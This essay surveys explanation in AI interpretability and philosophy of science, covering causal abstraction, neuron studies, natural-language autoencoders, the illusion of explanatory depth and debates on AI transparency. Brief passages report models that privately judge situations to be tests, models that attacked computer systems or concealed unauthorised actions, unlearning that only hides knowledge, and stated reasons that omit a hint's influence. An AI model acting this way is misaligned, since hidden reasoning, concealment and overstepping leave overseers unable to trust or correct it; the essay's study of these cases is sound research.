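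A deeper explanation of a neural network must do more than reproduce its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The brightness-difference rule is almost perfectly faithful in behaviour, but neither hidden unit computes that difference. In a more faithful account, the first unit raises the score when the first patch is bright, and the second unit lowers it when the second patch is more than a third as bright as the first. This account predicts what will happen if we switch a unit off. With two white patches and the second unit fixed at zero, the score rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and the label becomes "dense". The brightness rule can't be used to predict this change because it doesn't include the units.

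The theory of causal abstraction generalizes this idea. We sort a network's low-level variables into groups and assign each group to one variable in a simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables correspond systematically to interventions on the groups. This test fits Woodward's theory closely, since it judges a short explanation by what happens when someone changes the parts. It also gives us a reason to accept "the second unit lowers the score" as a description of the network rather than just a story about it.

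Finding the right abstraction can be hard even with access to every weight in a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, although both explanations seemed sound. The field therefore needed a way to decide between explanations.

One proposed method, called compact proofs, measures how far an explanation helps someone prove a guarantee about a network. The small network shows how it works. If each patch has 256 possible brightnesses, there are 65,536 images, and we could run the network on every one. That brute-force proof corresponds to the trace. It gives exact results, with about 11 of every 45 images labelled "dense", but takes 65,536 calculations. A shorter proof starts from the assumption that x₁ is greater than x₂ + 1/3:

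> 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ > 1 + 1.5x₂ ≥ 1
>
> 4x₁ − 4.5x₂ > 4/3 − 0.5x₂ > 1

The last step holds because x₁ can't exceed 1, so x₂ must be less than two thirds. Both conditions for "dense" are satisfied, so two lines of algebra cover about 10 of every 45 images. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but it required far less calculation. A good explanation gives a strong guarantee for little calculation, and both can be measured without asking whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find the method promising, although nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

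### Which virtues make an explanation deeper?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compile a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They include only virtues they regard as signs of truth, and define most of them mathematically. The right-hand column below shows what each virtue mainly concerns, in the terms used so far.

| Virtue | What it measures | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
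| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data used to develop it | Truth |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes later data | Truth |
| Consistency | Whether it avoids contradicting itself | Truth |
| Falsifiability | Whether tests could refute it | Truth |
| Being hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse, after allowing for complexity | Truth |
| Precision | How narrowly it limits what to expect | Truth and depth |
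| Unification | How well it connects different observations | Depth |
| Lawfulness | Whether it uses general principles | Depth |
| Simplicity | How few entities it needs, or how short it is | Depth and audience |
| Prior probability | How plausible it is given background theory | Truth and audience |

The mathematics for unification shows what they have in mind. A related virtue, co-explanation, applies the same idea to data already observed. If x₁ to xₙ now stand for observations and E for the explanation, its co-explanatory value is

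> log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two mammograms a probability of one half of being labelled "dense", but also implies that they must receive the same label. The probability that both are labelled "dense" is then one half, compared with one quarter if the labels were independent. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so connecting the two results raises the explanation's score by one bit (log₂ 2 = 1).

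A connection need not be causal, though. The barometer connects observations of many storms and helps to predict them, so a theory based on its readings might score well on accuracy, precision and co-explanation. But it would not explain the storms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by making a causal mechanism a condition of validity before they consider most of the virtues. Their framework therefore resembles Woodward's in having both a minimum requirement and a scale, and it relies heavily on the minimum to distinguish shallow prediction from explanation.

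Simplicity is harder to classify. A short description makes a network easier to work with, and finding one often requires finding out which details make no difference. But how short a description can be depends on the concepts already available. For example, "radiologically white tissue" is a short description only for someone who already understands X-rays. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its interpreter for this reason, and also because people need different amounts of precision. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe will want more detail than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. These differences affect which correct answers are worth finding, but they don't make the answers themselves depend on the interpreter.

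Researchers often look for circuits, groups of connected units that together perform a task. Circuit explanations are causal and testable, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that these explanations rarely connect one task with another or use general principles. An exception is the induction head, a component of language models that serves many different tasks. They suggest that researchers who collect circuits one by one risk becoming like a biologist who names every beetle without learning how the species evolved.

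### Experiments on real networks

Recent work on individual units, called neurons, tests some of these ideas on networks that people use. For years, many thought that individual neurons in large networks were impossible to interpret. One well-known neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mistaken.

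He tested it on InceptionV1, an early image classifier in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons. Between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons led networks to combine unrelated concepts, the small versions should instead have been the most confusing.

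These experiments intervene on a network's design to answer what-if questions that tracing a single network could not. They show that the last layer would have been much easier to interpret with a different architecture, and that the concepts would have been coarser with fewer neurons. The answers also apply to a family of networks, which is the kind of generality that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find missing from most circuits. But they depend on a judgement about when a neuron is "easy to interpret", so whether a neuron does one job or two isn't entirely a fact about the network.

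The same judgement affects Cammarata's estimates for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues looked at each neuron's positive and negative values separately. They estimate that about 90 percent of these have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, while they don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Watching neurons develop during training helped explain cases that had looked arbitrary. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

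Pruning a neural network tests what difference its neurons make more directly than finding out what activates them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes Goodfire's result for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations increased the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. The remaining 8 percent therefore account for nearly all of the model's average success at prediction.

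Setting most of those weak activations to zero would apparently change very little. Woodward's reply to Franklin-Hall requires this kind of result, because it gives researchers a reason to leave detail out. If the loss were 2.0, in the usual units, an increase of 2.9 percent would reduce the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next word from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. But this average doesn't show whether the reduction is spread evenly or comes mostly from a few rare tasks. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) had already warned that a small change in loss can mean a large loss of ability. His example was sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into simpler features. Inserting the best ones then available into a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less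 than a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers can also use neurons to test an explanation by changing a model's behaviour. Each neuron in the relevant layers of a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to the information passed between layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activated them most, then used those neurons' lists to steer models. This worked about as well as methods that need special training. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An explanation can thus identify a factor that changes a model's behaviour and still leave out much of what the behaviour depends on.

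Shone and Dunlap's study of "unlearning" shows more clearly what depth adds. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. There are at least two possible explanations for the failure: training may have removed the knowledge, or it may have added something that blocks the model from using it. Both predict the same wrong answers, but only the second implies that the model could use the knowledge again if someone removed the block. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and they used neurons to show how. "The model fails because of the unlearning training" is true in either case, but it is too shallow to answer the what-if questions on which the two explanations differ.

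### Settling for part of the explanation

Other researchers try to translate a model's internal activity directly into English instead of labelling each part. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, and a close reconstruction would be impossible if the description carried no information about the numbers.

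Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that in some cases the model took its situation to be a test, though its written output never mentioned this. This raises the what-if question of whether the model would have behaved differently if it had taken the situation to be real. A description can't answer that by itself, since a model might represent something that has no effect on what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including variations of the prompts. These checks matter because their training procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

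Such translations are very far from a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and completeness is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long tried to fully understand how networks produce their behaviour, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 he announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. He says models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The team also has to investigate cases where models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

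A year earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", is pragmatic in the sense of being useful, since they want to solve particular problems and measure whether they have succeeded. That doesn't imply that the truth of their explanations will depend on the audience.

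Depth still matters despite both changes. According to Lindsey, investigations of misconduct often depend on finding out which features of a situation drove a model's decision. That is a what-if question, and a wrong answer could lead developers to correct the wrong thing. The team has given up, at least for now, on answering all such questions about a model together. It chooses the ones whose answers would help prevent harm, and it is willing to work at whatever level of abstraction provides them.

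Nobody knows whether the larger aim is achievable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability relies on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most or all of what matters to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. The conjecture would fail if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts" that no one could translate into human terms. Cammarata's results are encouraging, since most of the neurons he examined represent familiar things, but a list of what neurons represent doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer. If people can't understand some of those combinations, they won't be able to use the deepest explanation of a network and will have to rely on shallower accounts that they can check.

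## Is a satisfying explanation more likely to be a true one?

People tend to stop checking an explanation once it feels right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, considers this a serious mistake. He describes the sense of understanding as a kind of confidence that a question has been adequately answered, and argues that this confidence is a poor guide to truth.

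The philosopher Charles Peirce compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock. Trout answers that alchemists surely felt the key turn too. The ancient physician Galen must have found it gratifying to attribute melancholy to black bile. The astronomer Ptolemy was wrongly confident that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Given this, and the fact that heavy things moved towards the earth, he saw no point in looking for the causes of falling.

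### Two sources of false confidence

Trout thinks the feeling often comes from two familiar biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterward they asked the same people to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates were too high for outcomes people believed had happened and too low for those they believed had not. Three to six months later, 84 percent showed the bias. Anyone explaining an event is in a similar position because she already knows how it turned out.

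Trout describes a way to demonstrate that people can easily explain a false result. You tell a colleague that an experiment found people are more likely to help a stranger when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably call the result obvious and explain it. The experiment, by John Darley and Bibb Latané, found the opposite. If the colleague can explain the false result as easily as the true one, being easy to explain is not evidence that either result is true.

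The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people to pick the more frequent of two causes of death in the United States and to state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1 percent of the time, but they were wrong 27 percent of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong 10 to 15 percent of the time. Economists and demographers are also overconfident about their own subjects.

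These figures show that people are overconfident, but their confidence can still be evidence that they are right. In the same study, people who gave the longest odds were right 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who gave odds of 100 to 1.

Another weakness, according to Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), is that Trout cites no studies of how people explain things, and relies on a general bias towards overconfidence that some psychologists have challenged on methodological grounds. Picking the wrong cause of death is a mistake about a fact, and it doesn't follow that people make the same mistake about how well they understand something. Ylikoski thinks they do, but bases this on experiments designed to test it.

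### How well can you explain a zipper?

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best known of these experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the design. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account in which each step had to cause the next. They also tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.

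Their ratings of how much they had known at the start fell as they went through these steps, and Ylikoski reports that many were shocked at their ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Wilson reports in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that ratings fell little or not at all when people had to produce facts, procedures or stories instead. General overconfidence would not account for this difference, since someone who thinks she knows the capital of France or how to cook pasta is usually right.

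There are several plausible reasons why people misjudge their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A person who asks how a wireless speaker works probably wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Ylikoski adds that people seldom have to produce explanations, so they have little record of past failures, and that it is hard to tell in advance what a complete explanation would include. Knowledge of facts is easier to test, since a person either can or can't name a country's capital.

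People may also confuse other people's knowledge with their own. Wilson describes an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, who invented natural phenomena and asked people how well they understood each one. People gave higher ratings when the description said that scientists understood the phenomenon and that their explanation was easily available. Because the phenomena were invented, the higher ratings could not have come from knowing more about them.

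More recent work raises doubts about what the fall in ratings measures. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. The table gives the results of their second experiment, which had 327 participants. Cohen's d is the size of the fall relative to how much the ratings varied, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small.

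| What people did between ratings | First rating | Second rating | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the device they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.19 |
| Explained a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Copied out a description of a room | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.13 |

People who tried to explain how a helicopter flies lost confidence in their knowledge of zippers. People who had explained nothing also lost confidence, but about half as much. In a third experiment, with 264 people, the topics included snow, earthquakes and trade with China. The effects were smaller (0.11 for the topic explained, 0.22 for the others and 0.08 for copying), but the pattern was similar.

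Wilson notes that Meyers and colleagues had people make all their second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged them to compare the devices. But in her own experiment, where people explained six of twelve devices, ratings also fell further for the unexplained devices. She mentions regression to the mean as another possible cause of the illusion. Very high or low ratings are partly due to error, so a second rating tends to be closer to the average. But that should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it doesn't easily explain why the average fell.

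It may be reasonable for someone who fails to explain a helicopter to wonder whether she also overrated her understanding of zippers. But if so, her first rating for zippers was partly a guess based on how knowledgeable she felt in general. These experiments therefore give good evidence that people can feel they understand a mechanism without being able to describe it. They give less evidence about people who read someone else's explanation and find it satisfying.

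### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested that situation in 2008. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the "frontal lobe brain circuitry" involved in self-knowledge, which added nothing to either explanation.

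The bad explanation repeats the finding in other words and is not false, so the experiment tests whether satisfaction tracks depth, not whether it tracks truth. The good explanation implies that people would make better estimates if something helped them set their own knowledge aside. We learn nothing from the bad one about what would change the estimates, so it fails Woodward's minimum requirement for an explanation.

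Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

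Later studies generally support the effect. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings of explanations. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing an explanation was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. So some people may enjoy an explanation more without believing it much more. Pictures of brains seem to matter less than people once feared, and *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* finds little evidence that they have an unusual influence.

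Väth and colleagues ran two replications of their own. Between 2008 and 2022, they had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one version of the curse of knowledge explanation from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 alone and 0.28 with neuroscience. The bad one averaged −0.04 alone and 0.07 with neuroscience, so adding neuroscience mainly lowered these students' ratings of the good explanation. But the results varied widely from year to year, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students.

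In their online study, which used all 18 findings, 430 participants rated explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings most among people with little expertise. By the study's estimates, it raised the ratings of people with only a high-school diploma about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. The effect disappeared at a level of expertise somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience.

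The statistical model that Väth and colleagues fitted implies that, at an average level of expertise, people would rate roughly 68 percent of good explanations and 52 percent of bad ones positively. If half of the explanations someone reads are good, learning that she was satisfied with one should raise our estimate of the probability that it is good from 50 percent to about 57. Satisfaction is therefore only weak evidence of a good explanation, even though the "bad" explanations here had no explanatory content.

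Expertise can make a satisfying explanation more likely to be true. Väth and colleagues cite a study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap. However, some experts in the online study gave the bad explanations two or three points. Ylikoski gives reasons to expect scientists to make such misjudgments. At the edge of their field, they have no expert's answer to check their own against, and journals give detailed instructions for reporting methods but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other specialties, whose understanding they can judge only by indirect signs such as reputation.

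### What people like in an explanation

People like other additions to explanations besides neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they tend to prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. They also like explanations that give a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in a study of 322 people that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying, so length can't account for the whole effect of neuroscience.

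Some of these preferences may come from habits that are usually reasonable but sometimes mislead. A long explanation often contains more information than a short one, and an account of the brain often does show what a person's behaviour depends on. Hopkins and colleagues found in 2016 that in several fields, not only psychology, people preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more basic science. In each case the reader responds to a feature that deeper explanations often have, without checking whether it adds anything to this one.

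Other preferences match Woodward's standard more closely. In a 2000 study described in Scientific American Mind, Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng showed college students how often plants bloomed after receiving plant food of various shapes and colours, then asked them to judge how much influence each factor had. Lien and Cheng found that people favour whichever description of a cause relates it most strongly to the effect.

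Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of plants given red or orange food bloom, and 10 percent of those given blue or green food do. If we describe the cause as "red", 90 percent of plants with the cause bloom and about 37 percent of those without it do, assuming equal numbers of plants get each colour. If we describe it as "a warm colour", the figures are 90 and 10 percent. The second description better separates the plants that bloom from those that don't, and it correctly implies that changing the food from red to orange would make no difference. It has the same advantage over "red" that "red" has over "scarlet" in explaining the behaviour of the pigeon that pecks at anything red.

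Tania Lombrozo has found a similar preference for causal relations that remain stable when circumstances change. Stability is close to what Hitchcock and Woodward call invariance, so depth seems to affect how satisfying people find an explanation, as do jargon and length. Trout's conclusion therefore looks too strong. But a preference for strong and stable relations helps only if the relations are real. A reader who doesn't know the subject may like an explanation because it describes a relation as holding everywhere, even if that relation isn't real.

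### Is the feeling any use?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of an explanation to an orgasm. Sexual pleasure encourages reproduction even though most sex produces no children. Similarly, the pleasure of explaining could encourage people to investigate the world even though many of their explanations are false. Satisfaction would then help science without making any particular satisfying explanation more likely to be true.

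Keil holds, and Ylikoski agrees, that the feeling also signals when people know enough to act, since understanding anything completely would take enormous effort. The signal can be useful without being very accurate. Someone who wants to zip up a coat can stop learning about zippers quite early. Trout worries about the same signal because a scientist who stops too early may never find the right explanation. Keil and Trout can both be right, because stopping early does much less harm with a coat than with a disease.

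Ylikoski, citing the philosopher Stephen Grimm, treats the feeling of understanding as a fallible indicator of understanding. He takes understanding to be an ability to answer what-if questions, which people can have without the feeling. Trout's own examples support separating the two. In speech experiments, people recognised words faster in voices they had heard before, although they had not noticed that they were learning the voices.

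De Regt, too, treats understanding as a skill rather than a feeling. In his reply to Trout, he argues that understanding is pragmatic but still matters to scientific knowledge. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, because Trout treats understanding as objective and de Regt lets it vary with context, but notes that both identify it with what people can do. The evidence on hindsight and overconfidence is therefore a reason not to trust the feeling of understanding, but it isn't a direct objection to de Regt's view that scientists need theories they can use.

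Trout also admits that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure explanations. Darwin found it hard to believe that a false theory could explain so much so satisfactorily. The physicist Jean Perrin wrote of his wonder that very different methods gave the same figures for molecules, which made their existence almost certain.

The agreement between the measurements gave Perrin excellent grounds for confidence. Anyone who knew about that agreement would learn little more from hearing that he also felt satisfied, just as a barometer reading adds nothing to a forecast once we know that the atmospheric pressure has fallen. His satisfaction is useful mainly to people who can't examine the measurements, and then only if they have reason to think that his feelings usually follow the evidence. As Trout says, people's judgements of their own accuracy are dependable only when they already have a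 good theory of the subject.

### When a machine gives the reasons

None of these experiments used explanations of AI, so they suggest how satisfaction could mislead users but not how often it does. There is some reason to expect the problem to be worse with AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people who can easily get answers from search engines or AI may believe they already know them, credit the source with more knowledge than it has, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Sloman and Rabb found a similar effect with invented phenomena when people thought scientists could explain them.

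A language model can also easily add length, technical terms and extra causes to an explanation, whether or not its answer is correct. If readers have learned to treat these features as signs that an author knows the subject, those signs will be unreliable when the author is a model.

An explanation of an AI's output can be wrong about the subject or about what caused the output, and even an expert who finds it satisfying may miss the second error. Suppose a program marks a scan as suspicious, and the explanation it outputs is that a growth has an irregular edge. A radiologist sees the edge and is satisfied. Her training lets her judge well whether the edge is irregular and whether that is a sign of cancer, but it doesn't help her detect whether the program reacted to a stray mark on the film instead.

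Hindsight could make this harder to notice, because she sees the label before she judges the reason. It would be safer to show her the reason without the label and ask her to guess the program's label, or to let her commit to a diagnosis first.

The same problem arises when a language model answers a question and then states its reasons. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they describe what caused the answer. Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question with a note saying that a teacher favours B. It chooses B and supports the choice with facts about the subject. The researchers then ask the same question many times without the note, keeping everything else the same. If the model now usually chooses A, the note influenced its answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention the note leaves out an important cause. Every fact in that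 explanation could still be true. A reader who saw only the answer and the reasons could not discover the omission by reading more carefully, and would have no reason to feel less satisfied.

This test examines one factor at a time, so passing it doesn't prove that the stated reasons are complete. The order of the answers might affect the model's output even if the teacher's note doesn't.

To find out whether users' satisfaction with an explanation is evidence of anything about an AI, we have to compare it with what they can do afterwards. For example, suppose one user of the small network that labels pairs of patches "dense" or "not dense" reads that it "detects dense tissue by recognising a bright first patch", and takes this to mean a patch more than half as bright as white. Another reads that the label is "dense" when the first patch is brighter than the second by more than a third of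 the full range. The first explanation is easier to picture and mentions something medical, so it may well be more satisfying.

Both users then predict the network's labels for new images. If all brightnesses are equally likely, the first user will be right about 70 percent of the time and the second about 98 percent. Since 76 percent of all images get the label "not dense", the first user would do better by ignoring her explanation and giving that answer every time. Yet she may take her many successes as confirmation of the explanation. Her satisfaction would not be evidence that it is deep, and neither would her success rate until she compared it with that of this simple guess.

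If both users saw the correct label after each of 20 predictions, the first would typically make about six mistakes and the second none or one. This feedback could bring their satisfaction closer to the quality of the explanations they had read, although Ylikoski warns that readers' judgements of their own comprehension are hard to improve. Any improvement would apply only to the kind of question they had practised. For example, the second user could predict almost every label and still be wrong about what would happen if someone switched off a hidden unit.

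## Should more be asked of explanations of AI than of other explanations?

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Hardly anyone makes the same demand of judges or loan officers, who can give reasons for a decision but can't describe what went on in their brains as they reached it. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) calls this a double standard and argues against it.

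### Are people any more transparent?

Their argument has four steps:

1. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, but often don't know what really influenced them.
2. We accept these reasons as good enough for most purposes.
3. How much explanation we demand should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes the decision.
4. Programs can provide reasons of a similar kind.

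They conclude that we should not also demand an account of a program's inner workings.

Experiments support the first step. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had just turned down. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes do something similar, settling on a fair outcome and then searching for a precedent to justify it.

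For the fourth step, they give examples of explanations a car insurer could send to a driver. One lists how strongly factors such as her age and her trips at night counted for or against her. In another, the insurer tells her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night. People give each other reasons in much the same way, mentioning a few important considerations without describing the activity of their neurons.

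The statement about night driving answers a what-if question, so Zerilli and colleagues object to demands for detail but could accept a demand for depth.

The third step is more controversial, because one program may decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that high stakes justify closer scrutiny of people as well as machines. They accept that regulators could hold AI to a stricter standard of accuracy or fairness if it could far outperform people. But they know of no one who has argued that machines could be more transparent than people, so they don't make the same exception for explanation.

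### Looking inside the machine

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that we should expect more of programs than of people. They start from a premise that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. They add that engineers are responsible for a program's design, can inspect it far more easily than anyone can inspect a brain, and can change it if they find a fault.

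One example is the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX that killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system that relied on this one sensor pushed the nose down. We could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high. But the same would be true of a system that had compared three sensors, all of them faulty, so engineers can't learn from this explanation what to change. They need to know that the design depended on a single sensor.

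The example shows what engineers need, but a driver who wants cheaper insurance has no use for a description of the insurer's software. Investigators also look inside people when something has gone badly wrong, for instance to learn whether a pilot had a stroke. A single rule could require people and programs that make decisions to be as open as the purpose requires, within practical limits. In practice this rule would demand more of programs because they can be more open, but it would not be an unfair double standard.

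Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks whose internal features have no ordinary meaning. They imagine an image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog partly by calculating

> x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x stands for the colour of one pixel. Nobody could translate this into a belief about dogs, so they think we have to describe the network's design instead. Yet the insurer's kind of statement doesn't require a belief. It may be true that the label would have been "dog" if the second pixel had been blue. The trouble is that this may hold for one picture and no other, which makes it a very shallow explanation. Someone who can't work out what the formula implies for other pictures won't gain much from reading it, so the argument is better seen as a reason not to use such networks for important decisions.

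Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be as opaque as AI but says human opacity is less dangerous. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly and differ widely in their data and goals, so they may produce new kinds of discrimination or follow instructions in harmful ways that no person would choose. These problems could be harder to notice if the systems gave plausible reasons for their decisions.

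Human decisions are not always safe either, and Hill himself says that people will go on being racist in predictable ways. But our familiarity with people helps us use their short explanations. If a loan officer says that an applicant has too much debt, we can guess how she would treat someone with twice as much. We can't assume that we could guess this for a network, so we learn less from the same explanation.

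We can also hold the officer to the reason she gives. In follow-ups to the experiment with photographs, people who had justified choosing a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose that face later. Their reasons predicted their later choices, even though they misdescribed the earlier ones. But when a separate program generates reasons for a network's output, the network doesn't change. Zerilli has since proposed a suitable test, which is whether the reasons given for an AI's outputs predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs. This test holds AI and people to the same standard, but someone has to run it before relying on the reasons.

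### What are explanations for?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal. People want it for the sake of other things, such as fairness and safety, and there may be other ways to get them. A bank can test whether its network rejects equally qualified male and female applicants at different rates without knowing how the network works. Krishnan thinks people who call opacity "the problem" have confused one possible solution, interpretability, with the problem itself.

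She also doubts that a causal account would give people what they want. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked to justify an answer and responds with "an account of how their neurons are firing". That account could be accurate without showing that the answer was justified.

Erasmus and colleagues are persuaded that there are other solutions, but they don't think it follows that we should stop trying to define interpretability. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept either. A more practical reply is that interpretability can be hard to replace, even if it is only a means to other ends. Comparing refusal rates can show that a bank treats women worse on average, but a woman who wants to contest her own refusal needs to know what it depended on. Safety tests have a similar limit,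 since they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, take a position close to Krishnan's. They argue that an algorithm better serves fairness, trust and the right to contest decisions by helping people understand why its decision is correct than by being open about its inner workings. Their view is attractive when the decision is correct for the reasons given. But suppose a network refuses a loan because of a typing error, and the bank then finds respectable grounds for the refusal. The applicant receives a justification, but the error that caused the refusal remains undiscovered.

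### When accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already manages without many of the explanations people demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on evidence that these drugs work. Some treatments based on convincing theories, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

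If an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a simpler one finds 90, a hospital that chooses the simpler program will miss five more. London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless good evidence shows that other benefits make up for such losses. He wants regulators to limit each program to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Before doctors use a program, trials should also compare it with current practice.

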